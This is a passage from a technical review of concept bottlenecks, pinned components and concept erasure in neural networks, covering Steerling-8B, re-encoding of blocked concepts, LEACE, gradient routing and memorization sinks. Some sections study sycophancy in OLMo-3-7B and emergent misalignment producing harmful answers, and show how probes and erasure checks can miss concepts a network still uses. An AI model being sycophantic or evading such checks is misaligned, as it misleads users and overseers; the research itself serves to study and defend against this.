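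The argument that the concept module's overhead doesn't grow with scale rests on comparing models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. In both kinds of language model tested, the module caused only a small, fixed change in how quickly performance improved with scale. Its share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer to 4% in Steerling, and it would be below 1% in the largest current models. This assumes the concept list stays the same length, though a more capable model might need a longer one.

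The evidence is weaker at Steerling's size. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. On seven benchmarks, it averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

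### What further training did to Steerling's concepts

Steerling then went through two more stages of training, which makes it an unusually direct test of whether named concepts survive retraining. Madsen and colleagues kept training the concept module in both stages, using labels from the same annotator to keep the known concepts from changing.

The first of these stages, mid-training, used 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. Earlier, the researchers had often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true ones before they reached the output layer. They phased this out so the model had to rely on its own predictions. They also raised the dropout rate for ε from 0.1 to 0.3 and limited each token to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. They kept the concept losses on except during four short phases near the start, when the model learned to respond to steering.

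| Measure | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and words, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the first stage, while the researchers were replacing fewer of the model's predictions with true concepts. Nothing in the small-scale tests had suggested this would happen. The overlap fell partway back during mid-training, after the researchers extended the overlap penalty to cover ε.

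The final stage, post-training, taught Steerling to follow instructions, using conversations that the annotator had also labelled. The concept losses still applied, but only to the model's final reply in each conversation. Concept contribution and the match between names and words improved again, while Madsen and colleagues report more overlap between known and unknown concepts. They had aimed only to preserve the concepts and were unsure why the measures changed.

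These results suggest that continued supervision can keep a concept module working through substantial retraining, but the measures could miss changes in individual concepts. The concept loss is an average over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability regardless of the text, 10 in 33,000, would have a loss of about 0.003. A model with a loss of 0.002 could therefore still make many errors.

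A language model produces the match score by rating how well a concept's name fits the words its vector promotes most. The score tests what a concept does to the output, but not which passages activate it. It is also an average over a random sample, so it could stay near 3.8 while some concepts came to fit their names less well and others better.

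## How a network re-encodes a concept that has been blocked

The pins described so far hold a concept in place so that the network can use it. A developer can also use a projection or a penalty to stop the network from using a concept, such as the landscape behind a bird. The pin blocks one direction, but the network may start to encode the landscape elsewhere as training continues.

### An early warning from text classifiers

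Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative without encoding the writer's race, which they inferred mainly from dialect. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict race from the network's activations, and trained the network's encoder to make it fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

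They then froze the finished encoder and trained a new classifier on its activations, with the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. The method had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's failure suggested. The adversary may have missed what the new classifier found because the encoder kept changing during training. A probe that takes part in training is therefore poor evidence of what the trained network encodes, and researchers now usually fit a new one afterwards.

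### Why a new encoding grows

Suppose a network has to predict a score y that equals the bird's shape plus half the background. Shape and background are independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit 1 encodes shape, unit 2 encodes background, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. A developer then blocks unit 2 and continues training.

The prediction has lost its background term, so its error on every photograph is −0.5 times the background. The head still uses unit 1, so training can reduce the error by adding background to that unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes unit 1 from "shape" to "shape + 0.05 × background". Later steps add more, until unit 1 contains shape and background in a ratio of two to one and the predictions are as good as before the block. Unit 2 stays blocked, and its incoming weights never change.

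The block has also changed unit 1, which was not pinned. The unit no longer encodes only shape, so a person who still calls it "shape" will misinterpret it.

Fel and colleagues derive the general result for a network with two linear layers. Let x be the input, W the encoder's weights and w the head's weights. The projection P = I − vvᵀ removes the direction v, which has length one and encodes the unwanted concept. The prediction is

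ŷ = wᵀPWx.

With e = ŷ − y as the error and half the average squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes W in proportion to

−(Pw) E[e x]ᵀ,

where E is the average over the training data. One column of W, which we can call W_b, determines how the encoder represents the background x_b. It changes in proportion to

−(Pw) E[e x_b].

This change is along Pw, the part of the head's weight vector that the projection leaves intact. Pw has no component along v, because vᵀP = 0. The old encoding therefore gets no gradient, and the new one grows along the direction that the head already uses for other features.

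The speed depends on E[e x_b], which measures how much the error varies with the background. It is zero in a well-trained network, because otherwise the network could reduce the error by using the background differently. Blocking the concept removes a term βx_b from the prediction, where β is how strongly the network relied on the background. The error becomes −βx_b, so E[e x_b] becomes −β, and W_b starts to grow at the rate βPw. After one step with learning rate η, the prediction again depends on the background, with coefficient ηβ‖Pw‖². In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.

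The new encoding grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how much of it already exists, so re-encoding starts at full speed. It is fastest for the concepts that would reduce the error most, which are the ones a developer is most likely to want to block. If a pin supplies the concept instead of blocking it, re-encoding the concept no longer reduces the error, and the network's other copies of it may even fade.

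In a simulation of the two-layer network, the correlation between the background and the direction the head used rose from 0.02 just after the block to 0.61 later in training.

### Stopping before the concept returns

If the linear network is trained for long enough, it goes back to relying on the blocked concept as much as before. Fel and colleagues show that a shorter run can keep part of the benefit of blocking it if the concept overlaps with useful ones. The network can then recover its accuracy by re-encoding the concept or by giving more weight to the useful features that resemble it. Both happen quickly at first, and the network shifts the extra weight back to the concept only later.

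The best time to stop training can be calculated in a simplified version of the model. If the concept has a correlation of 0.95 with a useful combination of features, the network has regained 53% of its old reliance on the concept by that time, and only 2.1% of the added error remains. Without that correlation, the network would have to regain 86% of its reliance to reduce the error as far. Stopping early gains almost nothing when the concept is only weakly correlated with useful features.

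### Many layers can rebuild it

In a network with a residual stream, such as a transformer, training pushes every block below the projection to write the concept back along a direction that later layers use. In the last block before the projection, the gradient can't change the part of the final linear map that writes along the blocked direction, but it can change the block's other weights, so what the block writes along that direction can still drift. Earlier blocks don't have this restriction and can keep writing the concept along the blocked direction. Blocks above the projection can also write along it again, because the projection acts at only one point in the stream.

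*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports an earlier case of relearning in DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers deleted the neurons most strongly associated with a concept, such as location, and retrained the model. The concept came back in the later layers, where it had been strongest, and also became stronger in middle layers 3 and 4. The middle-layer neurons also responded to unrelated or context-dependent aspects of the concept, so a label such as "location" would not have described them well.

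### Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

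The encoder was DINOv2, an image transformer, and all of its weights were trainable. To find the background direction v, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. These pairs gave the method information that the training images lacked, because they varied the background independently of the bird.

The penalties measure how much the head's output s depends on that direction. Two of them are

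Gradient: E[⟨∇s(z), v⟩²]

Gradient × Input: E[(⟨∇s(z), v⟩⟨z, v⟩)²].

Here ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ is how fast the output changes when the activation z moves along v, and ⟨z, v⟩ is how much of z lies along v. A network can satisfy the Gradient penalty if its head's output doesn't change along v. It can satisfy the other penalty either in the same way or by having its encoder stop producing activation along v.

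Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With a penalty on the encoder's final output, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the type of penalty. The researchers recomputed the background direction every 100 steps in these runs.

When they kept the penalty on the original direction instead, worst-group accuracy still rose, but the background direction moved away from the penalised one. Without any penalty, the background direction barely moved. This control is needed because ordinary fine-tuning can also rotate a concept's direction, so rotation alone is weak evidence that a penalty caused re-encoding. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) fitted probes for an animal's sex to an image model before and after training it to recognise individual animals. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.25 in the last.

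Freezing the encoder is another check, because a frozen encoder can't re-encode anything. With the encoder frozen, every penalty raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, and a probe for the original direction detected the background as well as before.

Recomputing the direction helps only if it happens faster than the network re-encodes the concept. With Gradient × Input and a new direction every 50 steps, average worst-group accuracy over ten runs rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the head's reliance on the background increased again after each update.

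The accuracy of 85% before any update shows that a fixed penalty can help. The derivation suggests that this is because, once the network can classify the training birds from the birds themselves, little error remains for the background to reduce, so there is little pressure to re-encode it. That pressure would last longer for a concept that adds information the permitted features lack. A penalty on a fixed SAE feature doesn't rule out re-encoding either, because the encoder can express the same concept through other features.

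### Blocking the wrong direction

A network may still use a blocked concept because the developer blocked the wrong direction in its activations. People often take this direction from a linear probe, which finds the one that best detects the concept. That direction can differ from the one in which the activations move when the concept changes, because training also steers the probe away from directions that vary for other reasons. The difference between average activations with and without the concept gives the direction of movement.

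In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed the direction of a least-squares probe. A new linear probe could still decode the concept perfectly, and task accuracy stayed at 79%. The network did not have to re-encode the concept, because the removal had not blocked it. On Waterbirds with a frozen encoder, penalizing the difference of averages gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for penalizing a probe's direction.

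A concept can also occupy several directions from the start. The same researchers trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest x-rays, using a frozen encoder. Every training patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, the usual treatment, so the classifier could detect the drain instead. Penalising eight directions associated with drains and similar cues worked better than penalising one. The extra directions may represent drains in different positions, or other misleading cues such as image borders.

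A developer can distinguish these problems from re-encoding by fitting a new probe after blocking the concept but before retraining the network. If that probe can still detect the concept, the concept was never fully blocked.

### Moved, erased or harder to read

Comparing probes shows what happened to a concept that the original probe no longer detects. The table gives each probe's AUC (0.5 is chance) in three experiments by Fel and colleagues.

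| Concept and method | Original linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in a language model, Gradient × Input | 0.931 | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Background in DINOv2, Gradient × Input | Near 0.5 | 0.84 | About 0.84 |
| Background in DINOv2 after block 9, LEACE | 0.44 | 0.59 | Above 0.98 |

In the language model, the concept shifted slightly and stayed easy to read. In DINOv2, every type of probe did worse after training with the Gradient × Input penalty, which suggests that the encoder erased part of the background information. The average activations for land and water backgrounds also merged within each type of bird, whereas with the Gradient penalty they moved but stayed apart. The erasure was incomplete, because the refitted probes' AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, which is still far above chance. With the same penalty in ResNet-50, an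 older type of image network, the background stayed linearly readable throughout.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) produced the third pattern. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The "if" direction relies on standard losses being convex, which means that a classifier's average loss on a group of inputs is at least the loss of its average prediction. For a linear classifier, that average prediction is its prediction for the group's average activation. If the inputs with the concept and those without it have the same average activation, the classifier can't do better than giving every input that one prediction.

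LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, it replaces an activation z with

z − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ],

where Δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations (assumed here to be invertible). The fraction is the amount of the concept that a linear probe would detect in z, and LEACE subtracts that amount along Δ.

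Groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose activations for land backgrounds are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for water are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. But the two numbers have the same sign for land and opposite signs for water, so a nonlinear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes this limit of linear erasure, so it includes nonlinear classifiers in its tests.

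The same thing happened after block 9 of DINOv2. LEACE made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still spread in different directions around that average. The nonlinear probe used that difference. The next layers could use it too, and within two layers both linear probes worked again. A developer who tested only the edited layer would have concluded that the background was gone.

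Fel and colleagues say that information about the background moved from the averages into the spread. However, a nonlinear probe fitted before retraining also stayed above 0.98. If the information had moved into a new form, that probe would probably have performed worse. Much of the nonlinear information may therefore have been there before retraining because LEACE had not removed it.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) offers some support from a different field. In its exploratory tests on chest x-rays, which used a single training seed, probes recovered a demographic attribute with an AUC of 0.961 from an ordinary model and 0.962 to 0.963 after LEACE.

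### Blocking the concept again and again

A developer who finds that a concept has moved can block the new direction as well, and repeat this as training continues. But this risks removing other concepts too. In the earlier two-unit example, once unit 1 contains both shape and background, blocking it to remove the background also removes the shape.

Fel and colleagues simulated this in a small network with six useful features and one unwanted concept. The network had one block of layers before the projection and, in two of the three versions below, another after it. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the concept and 60.8% without it. The table gives results from late in training, over five runs. R² is the share of the concept's variation that a linear probe can predict.

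| Projection | After the projection | R² of linear probe | Accuracy just after a new removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nonlinear block and head | 1.00 | 57–60% |
| Recomputed every 20 steps | Nonlinear block and head | 0.12–0.27 | 78.8–79.0% |
| Recomputed every 20 steps | Linear head only | Not reported | 50–51% |

With a fixed projection, the network re-encoded the concept along a new direction, from which a linear probe could decode it perfectly. Removing that direction during the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, below what a network without the concept could reach. The new encoding shared its direction with useful features, so the removal damaged those as well. The encoding and these features slowly separated as training continued.

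When the network had a nonlinear block above the projection and the concept was removed frequently, the network was about as accurate after 600 to 800 steps as if the concept had never been blocked. A linear probe could then recover little of the concept, but a nonlinear probe still had an R² of 0.95 to 0.96. When only a linear head followed the projection, the network couldn't use this nonlinear information, and repeated removal destroyed the useful features until accuracy fell to chance.

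Some of the nonlinear encoding existed before training. In an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept after linear removal, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. Repeated removal made the part of the activations carrying this encoding about three times as large relative to the whole, and the later block learned to use it.

It is uncertain how often a developer must recompute the direction to cause this change. Recomputing it every 20 steps was enough in one version of a toy network. In a similar version, run with a single seed, that interval still produced a linear encoding, and the nonlinear one appeared only at intervals of 10 steps or fewer.

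Larger models may not follow either version. In another experiment, the researchers penalised harmful answers in two language models and refitted the harmfulness probe after every update. A nonlinear probe's AUC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same difference as without the penalty.

### When re-encoding is mild or absent

The sycophancy result in the earlier table comes from OLMo-3-7B, a language model that learned from about 125,000 pairs of better and worse replies. This stage of training usually makes the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it more often abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Fel and colleagues penalised the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction in layer 17 of 32. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the general abilities it gained from the training.

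The AUC of the original direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe remained perfect. The sycophancy direction gained a new component at right angles to the original, but this stayed smaller than the part along the original. Blocking a concept can therefore change a network's behaviour without making the concept much harder to read.

This is a single run, though. The researchers recomputed the penalised direction every 10 steps, so the run doesn't show what a fixed pin would do. The probe's test was also fairly easy, because it compared fixed phrases, such as an apology for a mistake, with phrases in which the model stands by its answer. A perfect score shows that the model still distinguishes giving in from holding firm in such phrases, but sycophancy in ordinary conversation may be harder to detect.

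The weights changed most just below the penalised layer. When the researchers copied five neighbouring blocks from this part of the penalised model into a model trained without the penalty, they reproduced up to 76% of the penalised model's drop in sycophancy. Copying blocks from above the layer had no such effect. This fits the derivation, in which the blocks below a pin are the ones that adapt.

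A fixed projection can also succeed, at least during a limited period of training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice in a narrow field, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then removed them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning.

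Blocking the directions cut harmful answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the figure at 27.5%. If the model re-encoded the blocked directions, doing so didn't bring the behaviour back. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for following that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. It could still fully learn a harmless task with the same directions blocked.

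The derivation predicts that until the network learns a task, training should keep pushing it to rebuild whatever would help with that task. Nadaf blocked directions in several layers, which may have left the network fewer ways to rebuild, or the fine-tuning may have been too short. Nadaf measured the model's answers but didn't fit new probes to look for the blocked concept elsewhere in the network. When Nadaf removed the same directions only after ordinary fine-tuning, harmful answers fell by just 36%.

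## When the network comes to depend on the pinned component

A network can re-encode a blocked concept because doing so reduces its error. When a pinned component already supplies the concept, a second copy has little use, and the network may come to depend on that component.

### Sixteen flags for five topics

Ye and Cui (2026, *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*) built such a component into Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its residual stream holds 3,072 numbers for each token. They reserved 16 of these as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A topic's flags should be high when the model's reply draws on that topic and zero otherwise. The other 3,056 numbers were unconstrained and training could change every weight, so the model could have learned to set the flags correctly while relying on separate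 representations of the topics in the other numbers.

Other language models wrote the 50,000 training texts, each covering a random selection of the topics. A text could count as being about dogs without containing the word if the reply required knowledge of dogs.

Training had two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so the model could learn to use the flags before it had to compute them. In the second, they stopped doing this and trained the model to write the values itself, with the loss

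L = L_text + λ · average of (h − ĥ)².

Here L_text is the error in predicting the next token, h is a flag's actual value and ĥ is its target. The average is over all flags in all layers, and λ grew during training.

After training, the flags matched the topics from about layer 5 onwards. Earlier layers set them poorly, probably because those layers did not yet represent the text's topic. The flags also switched on while the model processed a user's question, although the loss covered only replies. Ye and Cui support these findings with examples and loss curves but give no error rate.

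### Overwriting the flags

Ye and Cui tested whether the model used the flags by overwriting them at every layer while it answered the request "Tell me a funny story". With the flags unchanged, the story was about an inventor and a parrot. With dogs and animals on, it was about a mischievous dog. With animals on and dogs off, it was about an owl and a squirrel. With dogs, animals and programming on, it was about a dog learning to code. When asked for its favourite animal with animals off and food on, the model talked about cooking instead.

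The output clearly responds to the flags, but the published evidence is only eight completions of two prompts, and two of those completions were generated without any overwriting. Ye and Cui don't report how often steering fails or compare it with adding a topic's direction to the original Phi-3-Mini, which might also steer the text. A more direct test of dependence would be to set the flags to their average values on ordinary text and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

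The first training stage also made this result likely. Each label describes a whole reply, so the flags indicated from the first word which topics were coming. A request for a funny story doesn't contain that information, so using the flags reduced the prediction error. Ye and Cui argue that nothing in the training required the model to use the flags, but the first stage directly rewarded it for doing so. Overwriting then recreates the conditions of that stage. Training a model with only the second stage would be a better test of whether dependence develops by itself.

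### Whether a second copy remains

Ye and Cui also checked whether the model still recorded the topics elsewhere. They fitted linear probes to layer 10 of the original model, using all 3,072 numbers, and to the trained model, leaving out the 16 flags. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Topic | Points lost | Original model | Trained model without flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
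| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (control) | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The probes averaged 71.9% accuracy, so a good deal of information remains outside the flags. If each topic appeared in half of the test texts, guessing would score 50%, and the probes would have lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. The loss would be about two-thirds for cats and less than a tenth for programming. The remaining information may not be a working second copy, because the probes read an average over the whole reply, and a reply about dogs usually contains words that reveal its topic.

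It is also unclear how much of the drop the flags caused. The training texts concentrated on the five topics, so fine-tuning on them could have changed how the model represents dogs more than how it represents finance, even without flags. A copy of Phi-3-Mini fine-tuned on the same texts without flags would separate the two effects. The probes were linear, so some of the missing information may still be present in a nonlinear form. All of these results come from one model.

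### Confining learning to chosen parameters

Further evidence comes from *gradient routing*, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method masks gradients during backpropagation so that chosen data update only chosen parameters, and it leaves the forward pass unchanged.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", gradients in layers 6 to 18 could pass through only one number in the residual stream. After training, that number was most closely aligned with the output for "California", followed by related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted gradients for those words. Adding to the number made the model write about California.

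Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data *absorption*. In their proposed explanation, routing creates features in the chosen region that also help to predict the related data. These features reduce the error on that data, so there is a weaker training signal for the network to learn the same features elsewhere.

Absorption can happen only if the region is active when the network processes the related data. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of data its own module and runs only one module per layer at a time.

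A network can also come to depend on a region for more than its intended subject. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small group of neurons and later deleted the neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little further training on web text repaired most of the general damage.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, explain how a network can come to depend on chosen neurons even when those neurons and the rest of the network are trained on separate data. The chosen neurons contribute to the network's predictions, so they affect the errors that the other neurons learn to correct. For a simple linear network, they prove that deleting the chosen neuron leaves a different network from one trained without that neuron's data, and that the difference grows with training. In their experiments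 with repeated children's stories, deleting the chosen neurons also worsened predictions on new stories more as training went on.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) varied how often the rest of the network could rely on such a component. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each specialised subject to a language model. While the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is also active with probability p. They score the result by the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means the model matches an ordinary one.

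With every module removed, the model scored 0.98 on general text when p was 0, about 0.93 when p was between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0.79 when p was 1. Having a module always available made the network depend on one. But because the modules were chosen at random, the network depended on having some module active, whatever its subject. Dependence alone therefore doesn't show that a component's name is right.

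### What seems to favour dependence

A network comes to depend on a pinned component only if the component supplies a more reliable signal than the one the network already has. Suppose a network has to predict c, which is 1 if a reply will involve dogs and −1 if it won't, with both equally likely. Its own estimate, z, is c plus random noise with the same variance as c. If the head uses only z, the best weight is 0.5, which leaves half of the variation in c unexplained. If a pinned component that equals c exactly is then added, training moves that component's weight from 0 to 1 and the weight on z from 0.5 to 0, because z now contributes only noise.

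If z had been exact from the start, its weight would already be 1 and the error would be 0, so the flag's weight would stay at 0. A network can therefore leave a perfectly accurate component unused if it has an equally accurate copy of its own.

Once the head ignores z, training on the head's errors no longer corrects the layers that compute z, and updates for other purposes can degrade z. In Ye and Cui's second stage, the model had to work out the topics itself, but once an early layer had written the flags, later layers could read them.

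A component that supplies a signal early in training can prevent the network from learning its own version. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, describe this in models with *sinks*, neurons that are active only for particular sources of text. They trained one model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article activated 500 shared neurons and its own selection of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 in each layer.

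Sinks receive fewer conflicting updates than shared neurons, so they learn the facts specific to an article first. The shared neurons then have no remaining error from which to learn those facts, and updates from other articles erode any copies they do store. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article but not facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article.

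The earlier *Memorization Sinks* experiments give more direct evidence that copies fade. Late in training, the loss on repeated stories with the sinks switched off began to rise, apparently because the shared neurons were losing copies they had held earlier.

Ye and Cui emphasise a third condition, pressure on capacity. The residual stream has limited room, and they argue that training therefore removes a second copy of a topic to make space for something else. As evidence, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles at 11.04 with no flags, 11.16 with 16, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128.

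Perplexity rose with the number of flags, but these figures don't establish that a shortage of room caused the rise. The first 16 flags added 0.12 to perplexity, the next 48 added 0.88 and the next 64 added only 0.18. If room grew scarcer with each added flag, the final 64 should have raised perplexity the most. Some of the increase could also come from fine-tuning on synthetic text, since the baseline appears to be the original model. A record of five topics might need only about five directions out of 3,056, so deleting it would free very little space.

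The fading of unused copies can explain Ye and Cui's probe results even if the network has enough capacity. In their 2026 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues gave each article between 50 and 250 sinks. With more sinks, the model memorized more, but there was no consistent effect on how much remained when the sinks were switched off. When articles shared more of their sinks, and so interfered with one another more, slightly more remained in the rest of the network. This fits an explanation based on interference but doesn't rule out the capacity argument, because the researchers varied the sinks and not the size of the shared part of the network.

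Larger models are another test, since their spare capacity should weaken the pressure to remove second copies. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish ones to a small set of parameters. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, so these could update the whole network.

In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 0.5% to 2% of the unlabelled text. This held with up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Smaller models confined their Spanish less well. Steerling-8B's reliance on its concept module also rose with computing power. Neither trend fits the capacity argument if larger models have more spare room. But the larger models also trained on more text, so they may have had more to store.

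### Whether the localisation lasts

In several studies, researchers deleted the localised part and then fine-tuned the network. If the rest of the network had kept a hidden copy, fine-tuning should restore the missing ability quickly.

Shilov and colleagues routed biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted that part. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach an ordinary model's loss on biology. A model trained without biology and closely related articles also needed 350. A model that learned biology normally and then unlearned it through a method called RMU needed only 50.

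Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern with story topics on the same score. The model with deleted modules recovered from 0.77 to 0.86, while models trained without those topics went from 0.78 to 0.87. After a different unlearning method, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to an ordinary model's. In the 2026 sink experiments, a model with its Harry Potter sinks switched off relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them learned them.

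These are stronger tests for a second copy than Ye and Cui's probes, because they show whether training can use the remaining information. Cloud and colleagues' test of the virology model was weaker because they tried to restore its knowledge with only 20 steps on two texts. Its remaining loss may therefore be a poor guide to what more thorough training could recover.

However, a developer who retrains a model with a pinned component leaves the component in place. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or erode the separation. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their sinks and suggest adding a penalty to preserve the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing during fine-tuning by adding new parts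 to a frozen model, but they call their evidence for absorption weak.

Some evidence suggests that the separation would last for a while without labels. When Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks and measured the updates that Spanish text would cause, the largest relative changes were still in the Spanish parameters. Roland and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with labels on only half of its data. With its modules removed, it scored 0.60 on the specialised subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained after filtering out only the labelled examples. But half of the data had labels throughout training, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the labels stopped.

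Ye and Cui kept the flag loss on until the end of training. Without it, earlier and later layers could change together and move the topics out of those 16 numbers, and the prediction error alone wouldn't prevent this. To find out whether this happens, researchers could continue training Phi-3-Mini on ordinary text without the flag loss, checking at intervals whether the original flags still match the topics and whether overwriting them still changes the text the model generates.
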